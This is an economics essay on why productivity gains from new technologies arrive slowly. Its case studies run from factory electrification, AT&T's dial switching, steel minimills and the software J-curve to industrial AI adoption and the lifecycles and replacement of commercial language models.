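In 1925, British and German factories used about as much electricity per worker as American ones had in 1912. Britain and Japan electrified later than the United States, and their productivity accelerated later too. Germany was an exception, since its growth after 1925 was not statistically faster than in its earlier good periods and was too slow to make up for the losses of the war years. Ristuccia and Solomou concluded that electrification was possibly necessary for a lasting acceleration but "by no means a sufficient condition". Even the first half of that conclusion is tentative, because the evidence covers only four countries, all disrupted by war and depression.

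They also dated the start of the American acceleration to about 1906, well before the decade David emphasised. After removing the business cycle, they found that trend growth rose until 1924 and then levelled off. The 1906 date is uncertain, because a smooth trend fitted to the whole period can start rising before the actual change. David and Wright checked that the cycle had not created the surge. Trend output per worker grew by 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 and 5.1% a year in 1919–29.

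### Earlier gains in counties and mills

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) found in *Powering Up Productivity* that factories that electrified early did not wait many years for the benefit, which is evidence against reorganisation being the main delay. They used census figures for 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near a hydroelectric plant could buy power more cheaply. Industries that used a lot of power, such as steelmaking, had the most to gain.

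Fiszbein and colleagues compared productivity growth in industries that used a lot of power with growth in those that used little. By 1900, the gap was already larger within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant than elsewhere. By 1920, output per worker near these plants had grown about 10% more in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use than in one at the 25th, beyond the difference between them elsewhere. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the power-intensive industries near hydropower had also bought more equipment per worker and employed people in a wider range of occupations, so the reorganisation seems to have begun quickly too.

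When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared industries nationally, they found the familiar long lag. The national series combines places that got cheap power at different times, just as the national curve for hybrid corn combines regions that got suitable seed at different times. Much of the lag that looks like slow learning may therefore have been time spent waiting for power lines.

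These results conflict less with David's than they seem to. Fiszbein and colleagues measured output per worker, whereas David measured TFP. Before 1919, most industries were using more capital per unit of output, so electrified factories could have produced more per worker while TFP hardly grew. Fiszbein and colleagues' method also compares industries within a county, which cancels out any benefit they all shared. It shows that some gains came early but does not measure the national total.

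Damron used North Carolina state reports to follow 714 individual cotton mills from 1905 to 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Electrified mills had total factor productivity about 12% higher than the others, but that could be because better-managed mills electrified sooner. Damron therefore measured how each mill's productivity changed when it electrified, relative to mills that did not, and found a gain of 9%.

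The mills had more spindles and more power per worker after electrifying, but this explained little of the gain. They were no more likely to run a night shift, and their cloth did not become noticeably more valuable. The reports do not describe the layout of any mill, so Damron concluded by elimination that the mills had gained mainly by rearranging their machines. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also much more productive than mills that kept some steam or water power, as one would expect if old shafting got in the way. But these were different mills, and newer buildings or better managers could account for part of the difference.

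A gain of 9% per factory is too small to explain manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s. The electric share of factory power rose by nearly 30 points that decade, so if every factory that switched had gained 9%, manufacturing TFP would have risen by less than 3%. It actually rose by 76%, and the lowest published estimate attributes a quarter of that growth to electrification, or about 15%. For electrification to have contributed that much, most of its effect must have come from factories that already had electricity and moved to unit drive, from new plants, or from industries with much larger gains than cotton. Damron found that electrified factories in other industries produced over 30% more per worker than those without electricity, but the gain was smaller when the comparison followed the same factories from 1915 to 1920.

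Mills within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify than those more than 70 kilometres away. Water-powered mills were less likely to electrify than steam-powered ones, which Damron attributes to the money their owners had already sunk into water power. Corporations electrified more than partnerships and sole owners, mostly because they had more capital.

### Ninety years of telephone switching

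In the early telephone network, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in 1978.

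Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives to find out why AT&T took so long to adopt automatic switching. Several common explanations for slow adoption do not apply to AT&T, which had plenty of capital, made its own equipment, and had followed automatic switching closely since the early 1900s. Mansfield's contagion account, in which news of an invention has to spread from firm to firm, does not fit either, though head office still had to persuade sceptical managers at its regional companies.

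AT&T also had a strong reason to automate. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 4,950 for 100 subscribers and about 50 million for 10,000. In a large city, a call might pass through two or three operators. AT&T needed more and more operators, and its engineers expected automatic switching to reduce the number needed by 70 to 80%.

Adoption was slow at first partly because automatic switching still needed improvement. The Bell companies initially rejected Strowger without replying, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. AT&T's own trials in the early 1900s produced no worthwhile savings or improvement in service. Automatic switches did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917, and AT&T then began recommending them for large cities.

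The rest of the business also depended on the operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and dealt with emergencies. Callers asked for a line by the name of its exchange and a four-digit number, which a dial with only digits could not handle. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the digits, so callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name. It also had to distribute new telephones and directories, teach customers to dial, rewire exchanges or put up new buildings for them, and get regulators to approve any price changes.

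Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can block automation. In the model, a company has ten activities, such as billing and directory enquiries, that each rely on call switching. An activity costs $85 when both it and the switching are manual. Automating either one saves $10, but having one automatic and the other manual adds $15.

| What the company automates | Cost of each activity | Total for ten activities | Changes to pay for |
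|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $85 | $850 | 0 |
| Switching only | $90 | $900 | 1 |
| Switching and all ten activities | $65 | $650 | 11 |

Automating the switching alone makes the company worse off, even if the switch is free. Automating everything saves $200, but the company has to pay for eleven changes instead of one. It may do nothing for years and then change everything together once the equipment is cheap or good enough. The model assumes that mismatches are costly, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

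Feigenbaum and Gross used census records from 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people to compare telephone employment before and after cities switched to dial. The number of operators fell by nearly half, while the numbers of clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers grew. This is good evidence that AT&T reorganised when it automated, but weaker evidence that the need to reorganise caused the delay before 1919. For that claim, Feigenbaum and Gross rely on the company's archives.

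The delay in the six decades after 1919 has a different explanation. AT&T knew by then how to convert an exchange, but small exchanges gained little from it. If the cost of manual switching grows with the number of possible connections, a town with a tenth as many subscribers saves only about a hundredth as much. By 1940, 98% of the 50 cities in the sample that were largest in 1910 had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. As in David's account of the reaper, adoption started where scale was largest and spread as the technology improved and smaller markets grew.

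Most of these cities were small enough to change to dial all at once, but they changed at different dates, so the national share rose gradually for nearly sixty years. Adoption under one well-informed owner followed the same kind of gradual curve as adoption by thousands of independent farmers.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which might have weakened its interest in cutting costs. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulators let it raise prices to pay for new equipment, which encouraged investment. They add that Britain's state-owned network took from 1912 to 1976 to automate, and Australia's from 1912 to 1991. But those networks faced little competition either, so the comparison does not show how fast competing companies would have moved. Some of AT&T's early competitors did install Strowger's switches long before it did, often in small rural exchanges that struggled to staff a switchboard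 around the clock. This suggests that the obstacles depended on the business as well as the switch, and that a small exchange could sometimes gain from automation for reasons other than the number of possible connections.

### Famous cases and the choice of dates

Case histories establish that a particular delay can happen and show the order of events. AT&T's history is enough to refute the idea that long lags always come from ignorance or lack of money. However, cases cannot show how common such delays are, because they have the same survivor bias as Mansfield's sample. Electricity and the telephone are famous because they eventually succeeded.

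Studies of delay also tend to pass over inventions that spread quickly, because there is little delay to explain. Feigenbaum and Gross mention vaccines and antibiotics, which spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without much change in how doctors worked. Averages from well-known case histories would probably overestimate both how long a typical invention takes and how much it finally achieves.

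The length of a lag also depends on the starting date. AT&T's network took 51 years to reach 60% dial service counting from Strowger's invention, but only about 23 counting from 1917, when the switches were as good as operators. The surge in factories came forty years after the first power stations but only a few years after electricity became cheap. As with tractors, the longer figures include the decades in which the invention was improved, in this case through better switches, motors and power lines.

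David himself warned in *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, against taking the parallel between electricity and computers too literally. David and Wright later wrote that the history of electrification could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge in productivity had to follow.

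## Steel, software and industrial AI in plant and company records

Government surveys and censuses follow thousands of factories, including many that fail and never become well known. Economists can use these records to check whether an industry's average changes gradually because each factory does, or because factories change abruptly at different times.

### Bursts of investment

Doms and Dunne (1998), in *Capital Adjustment Patterns in Manufacturing Plants*, studied more than 13,700 plants in over 300 industries. Many of the plants invested in large bursts, though the pattern varied greatly between plants. Caballero, Engel and Haltiwanger (1995), in *Plant-Level Adjustment and Aggregate Investment Dynamics*, found that such bursts made up a large fraction of these plants' total investment. If stopping a production line costs as much for a small change as for a large one, it makes sense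 to delay changes and make several at once.

Cooper, Haltiwanger and Power (1995), in *Machine Replacement and the Business Cycle*, found that a burst of investment is more likely the older a plant's equipment is, which fits the idea that plants save up changes. Bursts are also more common when the economy is doing well.

To add up the plants' decisions, Caballero and colleagues start from each plant's shortage of capital, the gap between the equipment it would like to have and the equipment it has. In simplified form,

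industry's investment rate = sum over all *x* of *x* × *A*(*x*) × *f*(*x*),

where *x* is the size of the shortage, *f*(*x*) is the fraction of plants with that shortage, and *A*(*x*) is the part of it that they make up this year, on average. If *A* were the same for every shortage, the industry would behave like one big plant that invests a little each year. In a sample of about 7,000 large American plants from 1972 to 1988, *A* was much higher for large shortages than for small ones.

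Suppose a plant's shortage grows by 4% of its capital each year, and the plant invests only when the shortage reaches 20%. Each plant then buys equipment once every five years. If one-fifth of the plants start the year with a shortage of 0%, one-fifth with 4%, and so on up to 16%, the last group reaches 20% and invests that year. The industry therefore invests 4% of its capital every year, the same as if each plant had bought 4%.

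If a tax cut raises every plant's desired capital by 4%, two-fifths of the plants reach the 20% threshold that year, and the industry's investment jumps to 8.8%. But if a recent boom has left every plant with a shortage of 8% or less, none reaches the threshold and the tax cut has no effect that year. Caballero and colleagues found this kind of variation in American investment. They concluded that the 1986 tax reform reduced investment more than it otherwise would have because the preceding expansion had made plants unusually sensitive to such changes.

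Even if shortages are not evenly spread, bursts of investment largely cancel out when their timing is independent. If 1,000 plants each have a one-in-ten chance of a burst in any year, there will be between about 90 and 110 bursts in two years out of three. Real plants are not fully independent, since a boom or a tax change affects many of them together. Still, Cooper and colleagues could track total investment quite well without knowing how the age of equipment varied across plants. Their predictions had sizeable errors mainly after large swings in investment. Replacement echoes therefore seem weak in manufacturing as a whole, except after an unusual boom or slump.

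Investment records alone cannot show how an invention spreads, because a plant may buy more of the old equipment. The sample of 7,000 plants also includes only those that operated throughout the period, so it misses any change from plants opening and closing.

### The steel minimill

In steel, more than half of the productivity growth came from plants opening, closing and taking market share from one another, and the rest from improvements within plants. A traditional integrated plant turns iron ore, coke and limestone into pig iron in a blast furnace, then makes it into steel in a second furnace. A minimill melts scrap metal in an electric arc furnace and can be profitable at a much smaller size. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, used census records of American steel plants from 1963 to 2002 to measure the minimill's effect. In their data, the average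 integrated plant shipped $647 million of products a year, and the average minimill $153 million.

Steel suits this kind of study because its products hardly changed. Hot-rolled bar, for instance, made up 23% of shipments in 1963 and 22% in 2002, so almost all the productivity growth came from better ways of making the same products. Between 1972 and 2002, steel employment fell by 80% and the industry's total factor productivity rose by 28%, compared with 3% in the median manufacturing industry.

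| Product | Minimills' share of US shipments |
|---|---|
| Steel ingots | 27% in 1977, about 40% in 1982, 59% in 1997 |
| Hot-rolled bar | 24% in 1977, about 40% in 1982, 68% in 1997, 81% in 2002 |
| Hot-rolled sheet | 15% in 1997 |
| Cold-rolled sheet | 14% in 1997 |

Minimills entered the sheet market last because sheet requires higher-quality steel than bar. Arc furnaces could not make steel good enough for sheet until a series of improvements that began in the mid-1980s, and minimills' share of the sheet market rose substantially only after 1997. Much of this delay was spent on further invention, as it was with hybrid corn in the American South.

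Even in bar products, minimills spread slowly. If their share followed a logistic curve at the average pace of 1977–2002, it would take about 42 years to go from 10% to 90%. No integrated plant converted to a minimill, so minimills could gain share only as companies built or expanded them and integrated plants shrank or closed. Integrated plants could last a long time; about a third of all steel plants operating in 1963 were still operating in 2002.

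Steel plant turnover was fastest during a slump. The value of shipments fell by more than half between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, but plants that opened between 1982 and 1992 took 20% of the market, compared with 5% for new plants in the previous two decades. Most of the new plants were minimills, and most of those that closed were integrated plants. The British firms studied by Anzoategui and colleagues adopted new technology more slowly in bad times, but those firms were deciding whether to change their own methods. A slump may delay that decision while also closing old plants that would have survived in a boom.

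An industry's productivity is an average over its plants, weighted by market share, so it can rise without any plant improving. If a plant with a productivity of 110 takes ten percentage points of the market from a plant with a productivity of 90, the industry average rises by 2 points. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker used this fact to separate the growth in steel productivity that came from plants improving from the growth that came from shifts in market share. Their own plant-level measure rose by 23% between 1963 and 2002. It differs from the 28% figure because it covers a longer period and corrects for differences in the prices plants paid and charged.

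| Source of growth, 1963–2002 | Contribution in points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Output moving from integrated plants to minimills | 6.3 | 27% |
| Higher productivity among minimills | about 5 | 21% |
| Higher productivity among integrated plants | about 12 | 52% |

The first two rows add up to 48%, hence the paper's conclusion that almost half of the growth came directly from the minimill. The paper's summary generously rounds the first row to about a third. The method also gives minimills and integrated plants equal weight. Minimills had less than half the market for most of the period, so weighting by actual market share would credit less of the growth to their own improvement.

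About two-thirds of the productivity growth among integrated plants came from the weakest ones closing and the better ones gaining market share. Minimills took over the market for bar, and integrated plants that specialised in bar tended to close, while those that made sheet tended to survive. Sheet makers were about 12% more productive than bar makers that used the same technology and belonged to the same firm in the same state. Salter's theory of scrapping predicts a similar pattern, in which a new technology first drives out the old plants that are most expensive to run.

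Collard-Wexler and De Loecker suggest that the minimill could account for 87% of the industry's productivity growth if it caused all of this reshuffling. This figure is best read as an upper limit, because foreign steelmakers were also putting pressure on American plants. They estimate that import competition could explain up to a third of the growth.

Minimills were about 25% more productive than integrated plants in 1963 but no more productive in 2002. A comparison in 2002 would have shown no advantage for minimills, even though they had transformed the industry, and would have left out the integrated plants that had closed.

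Buyers also gained, as the inflation-adjusted price of steel fell by half between 1982 and 2000. Prices of bar and ingots fell about 10% more than prices of sheet between 1982 and 1984, while minimills were gaining share in those products. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The productivity impact of new technology*, producers' mark-ups over cost also fell by half over the forty years. Competition can therefore pass much of an invention's benefit to buyers while many old plants are still running.

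### Software and the productivity J-curve

Tonnes of steel are easier to count than the trained staff and new procedures that a company builds up around new software, or the better layouts that factories adopted with electricity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call such assets intangible capital, and the productivity J-curve arises because national accounts mostly leave them out.

Suppose a company has 100 workers, who each make one unit of goods a year. Ten of them spend two years building a new ordering system. When it is ready, they return to making goods, and the company produces 6% more than before.

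| Year | Workers making goods | Workers building the system | Recorded output | Growth in recorded output per worker | Output including the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | none | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | −10% | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0% | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 106 | +18% | 106 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 106 | 0% | 106 |

The workers were just as productive in years 1 and 2 as before, but a tenth of what they made went unrecorded. An economist who counts only the goods will therefore conclude that productivity fell by 10% in year 1 and jumped by 18% in year 3. The extra 6 units in year 3 are the return on a system that took 20 worker-years to build. If the economist counted the system as capital, TFP would be the same in all five years.

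In the model, the error in a year's measured TFP growth is

measured growth − true growth = (1 − *η*)*s* *g*ᵤ − *η*(*g*ᵢ − *g*ₐ),

where *η* is unrecorded investment as a share of all output, *g*ᵢ is the growth rate of that investment, and *g*ₐ is measured TFP growth. The stock of intangible capital grows at the rate *g*ᵤ, and *s* is its earnings as a share of recorded output.

Early on, companies invest heavily but have little intangible capital. Suppose unrecorded investment is 2% of output and grows by 30% a year, while intangible capital earns 1% of recorded output and grows by 20%. Measured TFP growth of 1% is then too low by about 0.4 percentage points. Later, unrecorded investment might be 5% of output and grow by 5%, while intangible capital earns 7% and grows by 8%. Measured growth of 1% is then too high by about 0.3 points. Once investment and intangible capital grow at the same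 steady rate, the error is small.

Intangible capital is hard to measure directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from stock prices. If investors pay $3 for a company with $1 of recorded assets, the other $2 may reflect assets missing from its accounts. Among American companies from 1962 to 2017, each dollar of ordinary assets added about $1 to a company's market value, while each dollar of accumulated research and development added between $1.50 and $2.80, depending on the statistical method.

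"The Productivity J-Curve" had no comparable company data for computers and software, so it assumed that each recorded dollar comes with $9 of intangible capital. This was based on earlier research that found a total value of about $12, give or take $4, per recorded dollar. Under this assumption, true TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software accounted for most of the gap, and computer hardware for a smaller part. Research and development had almost no J-curve because companies had invested in it at a fairly steady rate for decades.

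| Period | Official TFP growth a year | Corrected TFP growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63% | 2.20% |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40% | 0.71% |
| Slowdown | 1.23 points | 1.49 points |

The correction raises growth in both periods, but more in the first, so it makes the slowdown after 2004 larger. Unrecorded investment in computers and software therefore cannot explain the slowdown, assuming each dollar of software brought the same amount of intangible capital throughout. If that amount rose after 2004, the correction for later years would be larger.

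These results depend heavily on the assumed $9. If the true figure is $1 or $2, the correction for software is much smaller. Stock prices can also be high because a company faces little competition or investors are too optimistic, rather than because the company built assets by reorganising its work.

If the correction is roughly right, part of the apparent delay between computers and productivity comes from how statisticians measure output. Companies in the 1990s were producing more than official figures suggest, but the extra output was training and new procedures, which their customers could not buy, so there was still a real delay before the final goods cost less to produce.

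Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether AI was already causing a J-curve in 2017. Companies had recorded between $26 billion and $39 billion of AI investment in 2016. For AI to explain why the American economy was growing more slowly than before the 2008–09 recession, companies would also have had to make $107 billion of unrecorded investment, about three to four times the recorded amount. The researchers considered that plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when companies were investing much less in AI.

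### Industrial AI in American factories

The J-curve model concerns whole economies, but factory surveys can show whether individual adopters go through a dip. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about AI. Their main sample covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, and a second covers about 55,000 firms whose AI use the bureau recorded for 2017.

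This AI predates chatbots such as ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. It includes cameras that look for defects, programs that predict when a machine will break down, and vehicles that steer themselves around a factory. To use such a system, a plant usually has to connect it to its machines and trust it with part of production. An office worker can start using a chatbot without doing either, so the results may not apply to generative AI.

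Only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and AI played a part in about 8% of production. When asked what prevented or delayed its use, 43% of managers named cost, 28% said they had no use for it, and 12% named a lack of expertise. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, so adopters do not seem to have been performing poorly beforehand.

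McElheran and colleagues combined each manager's answers into an index of AI use. Plants one standard deviation higher on the index produced about 10% more, after allowing only for their use of other data tools. But AI users also tend to be larger and have more equipment. After allowing for these and many other differences, plants one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33% lower TFP.

The negative result is statistically significant only when the comparison includes the plant's stock of equipment, so it is modest evidence on its own. A second method supports it. McElheran and colleagues followed the 55,000 firms from 2012, when they assume hardly any of them used AI, to 2017. Productivity fell by about 2% relative to other firms for each standard deviation of AI use. Because this method compares each firm with its own past, lasting differences between firms cannot explain the result.

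### The 44% estimate

A third method, instrumental-variable estimation, gave a much larger estimate of the loss, 44%. It uses something that affects whether a plant uses AI but has no other connection with the plant's productivity. McElheran and colleagues used whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants whose managers had not named it used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations.

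The published estimates imply that these plants also had about 5% lower TFP. If their extra 0.083 standard deviations of AI use was the only reason, a full standard deviation would lower TFP by about 44%. This figure comes from converting the 5% fall to logarithms, dividing by 0.083, and converting back to a percentage.

The multiplication also magnifies any error. If plants that did not lack expertise were 1% less productive for some unrelated reason, that would appear as a loss of about 11%. McElheran and colleagues therefore looked at single-plant firms and at workshops that make small custom orders, two groups in which the manager's answer did not predict AI use. In both groups, the answer was not significantly related to productivity either. This makes an unrelated productivity difference less likely but does not rule it out.

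Even if the estimate is correct, it is limited to plants that used AI only because they happened to have the expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants were more likely than average to belong to a firm with several plants, but 60% less likely to keep most of their information digitally. Plants with better data and a clear use for AI would probably have adopted it anyway, and the 44% estimate does not apply to them.

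### Old and young firms

The losses fell mainly on older firms. The estimates for 55,000 firms imply the following effects for each standard deviation of AI use.

| Age of the firm | Change in productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in output per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.1% | about zero |

Firms older than about 13 years lost in the first period, while younger firms gained from the start. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets lost less than others.

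Older plants may have lost productivity partly because they had established management practices that adopting AI disrupted. In the instrumental-variable results, plants at least 25 years old cut back on these practices when they adopted AI. Fewer of them had ordinary workers review performance figures, and fewer workers knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this could explain about half of the productivity loss at older plants. Factories had used these practices to learn from production workers, and an AI system that took over some of their work may have disrupted that learning.

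Firms of average age had recovered only a small part of their loss by 2021. Their output per worker grew by an extra 0.3% over four years, compared with an earlier loss of about 2% in TFP. Output per worker and TFP are different measures, but the figures fit the bottom of a J-curve better than a completed one. Employment also grew by an extra 0.8% for each standard deviation of AI use, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%.

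### Real losses and unrecorded investment

Measured productivity can dip for two different reasons. In the ordering-system example, the ten workers were building something useful that the accounts did not record. If they had instead spent two years correcting faulty orders, recorded output would have fallen by the same amount, but the company would have had nothing to show for it. An analyst cannot tell these cases apart from output figures alone, or from profits, because accountants subtract wages in both.

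Brynjolfsson and colleagues also blur this distinction. They count the cost of installing new equipment as part of a company's intangible capital, since a competitor would have to incur the same cost to catch up. That is reasonable for valuing a company, but it counts some disruption as output.

McElheran and colleagues found physical signs of disruption. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, which suggests that production was no longer running smoothly. They also had more industrial robots and fewer workers. The loss of management practices is further evidence of real harm, because the plants gave up something that had been working. All of these results use the same instrumental variable as the 44% estimate, so they apply to the same small group of plants and have the same weakness. Other kinds of investment can also be disruptive. Sakellaris and Zaverdas (2022), who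 studied Greek manufacturers, note that earlier research had linked bursts of investment to disruptions in productivity.

The plants may also have been building intangible capital. The surveys do not measure its value, so they show that part of the dip was real but not how large that part was. Some of the benefit may also appear elsewhere in the firm, in which case the losses at individual plants would overstate the loss to the firm. McElheran and colleagues estimate that AI use at a firm's other plants raised output per worker by about 40% at plants that did not use AI.

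### Firms that did not survive

The growth figures for 2017–2021 include only firms still operating in 2021, which could make AI look more beneficial than it was. Suppose 100 firms adopt AI and 100 similar firms do not, and each produces 100 units. Ten adopters close and the other 90 grow by 3%, while five non-adopters close and the other 95 grow by 1%. The surviving adopters grow faster, but the adopters' total output falls to 9,270 units, compared with 9,595 for the non-adopters.

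| | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that survive | 90 | 95 |
| Growth of the survivors | +3% | +1% |
| Change in the whole group's output | −7.3% | −4.1% |

Among survivors, adopters grew faster than non-adopters, but adopters as a group did worse than those that survived. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that counting only survivors probably makes their estimates of later growth somewhat too high. They do not report how often adopters closed, so the bias could be small.

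A firm deciding whether to adopt AI should account for the risk of failure, but closures can raise an industry's average productivity. Old steel plants closed partly because minimills took their customers, and their closure raised the average. If young firms gain from AI while older ones lose, manufacturing productivity could rise in a similar way as the young firms grow and the older ones decline. That would take longer than installing the software, since about a third of the steel plants of 1963 were still running four decades later.

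## How fast a new AI model replaces an old one

The language models behind chatbots run outside the customer's building, unlike the industrial AI of 2021, so the provider makes some decisions that a factory owner would normally make, including when the old version stops working. How quickly a new version replaces the old one depends largely on how people use the model. In an app such as ChatGPT, the provider chooses the default version, but customers whose own software connects through an application programming interface (API) name the version they want.

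### One release from start to finish

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5 in August 2025. By early December 2026 the model was close to the end of its life.

| Date | Event | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | OpenAI's staff test and use GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default in ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| From August 2025 | API customers start to use it | Each customer |
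| 13 February 2026 | It leaves ChatGPT for most users | OpenAI |
| 19 February 2026 | Last day in ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI |
| 11 June 2026 | API customers get six months' notice | OpenAI |
| 11 December 2026 | Planned shutdown in OpenAI's API | OpenAI |
| 5 February 2027 | Planned retirement on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Microsoft |

GPT-5 lasted six months in ChatGPT, but it should last sixteen in OpenAI's API and eighteen on Azure. Its successor, GPT-5.1, lasted about four months in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT end dates come from OpenAI's help pages, the API dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and the Azure date from an automated answer on a support site run by Microsoft (2026).

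These notices begin with the public release, so they don't show how long OpenAI's staff had already been using GPT-5. Many models also have a limited release first. OpenAI offered a preview of its reasoning model o1 twelve weeks before the full version of December 2024 (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, *State of AI*, 2025). Google made a restricted version of Gemini 2.0 Flash available about two months before the full release, but the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro was only about ten days (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025). AI developers sometimes test a model in public under a false name. Shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-4.1, people were using it as "Optimus Alpha" on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models.

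A limited release can also last indefinitely. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only to approved customers, according to the software-support tracker endoflife.date. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes two levels of access to its cybersecurity models, both for approved defenders. Anyone else who is ready to switch has to wait for the developer's permission.

### Defaults and shutdown dates

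When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, it also removed GPT-4o, which many people had been using. *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and Other Older Models from ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users objected. VentureBeat describes a passionate movement to preserve the model, so these users did not see the newer version as simply an improvement.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after its first attempt. By then the model accounted for only 0.1% of daily traffic, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026). People who never opened the model menu used whatever OpenAI had chosen for them, so that small share does not show that nearly everyone preferred the new models. Some business customers kept GPT-4o until April in custom chatbots they had built on it.

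ChatGPT moves its users to a new model by default, but an API customer's software keeps calling the same version until someone changes it. Even a model name without a date can refer to one fixed version. In Anthropic's API, "claude-opus-4-5" refers to the same model as the longer name that includes its date.

The table shows how long several API versions lasted, using dates from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The first date comes from the version's name and can be a few days before its release.

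| Version | Date of version | Retirement notice | Shutdown | Life in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | April 2026 | October 2026 | 40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | June 2025 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | October 2026 | January 2027 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | April 2026 | June 2026 | 13 |
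| GPT-5 | August 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | September 2026 | November 2026 | 14 |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. But it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in October 2026. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI did not say whether either applied.

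The provider of an AI model decides when to shut down each API version, usually one to two years after release. The version works as well on its last day as on its first, and then every request to it fails. Customers normally can't keep using it much longer than that, whereas a factory owner can run an old machine for decades.

### Usage after a release

API customers can switch to a new model at any time between its release and the old model's shutdown. The most detailed public records of their choices come from OpenRouter, which measures use in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

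In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected daily figures for 249 models from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and looked closely at three releases: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Use of each model jumped soon after its release and levelled off within a few weeks, although Gemini 2.5 Pro kept growing at a slower rate. Hybrid corn spread far more slowly, taking at least four years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual acreage in a district.

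A new model did not always replace an old one. As people took up Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly the same amount. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was soon used more than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, and none of them lost users at that time. Its users seem to have been new to OpenRouter or to have found new work for a cheap, fast model.

Growth on this scale can make the average model in use newer even if no customer switches. Total use of OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion during the three months Fradkin studied. If every existing customer had kept its old model and all the additional use had gone to new ones, the new models would have handled 80% of tokens by April. This growth corresponds to a very large *g* in the replacement formula.

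OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Its records leave out ChatGPT and popular coding tools such as Cursor, and much of the recorded use is programming or role-play with fictional characters. People who buy through a marketplace designed to make switching easy are also probably more willing to switch models than a bank or a hospital is.

Demirer and colleagues extended the OpenRouter records to December 2025. The ten most-used models that month handled about 60% of all tokens. The same ten had handled about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. A leading model typically held first place for only a few months.

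The speed of replacement varied by type of work. In programming, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. People who used models for trivia or marketing had not yet moved to the latest version of the model they favoured. Customers also differed in how good a model they wanted. On an index that combines eight benchmarks, the average model used for programming scored 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation.

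The same index allows a rough comparison between the best available model and the models in use. In January 2025, half of all tokens came from models that scored 0.30 or less. By the end of the year, that midpoint had risen to 0.44, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Slow switching explains only part of the gap, because a customer who translates product labels may never need the best model.

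### Azure customers and older open models

Demirer and colleagues checked their results against records from Azure, whose customers probably include more large, established companies. The records cover individual firms from July 2023 to June 2025, but include only a selected group of customers and a restricted set of models, mostly OpenAI's. When GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, the share of firms using each of the two most popular existing models fell immediately and steeply. Even on Azure, the leading models differed between industries, so firms did not all switch together.

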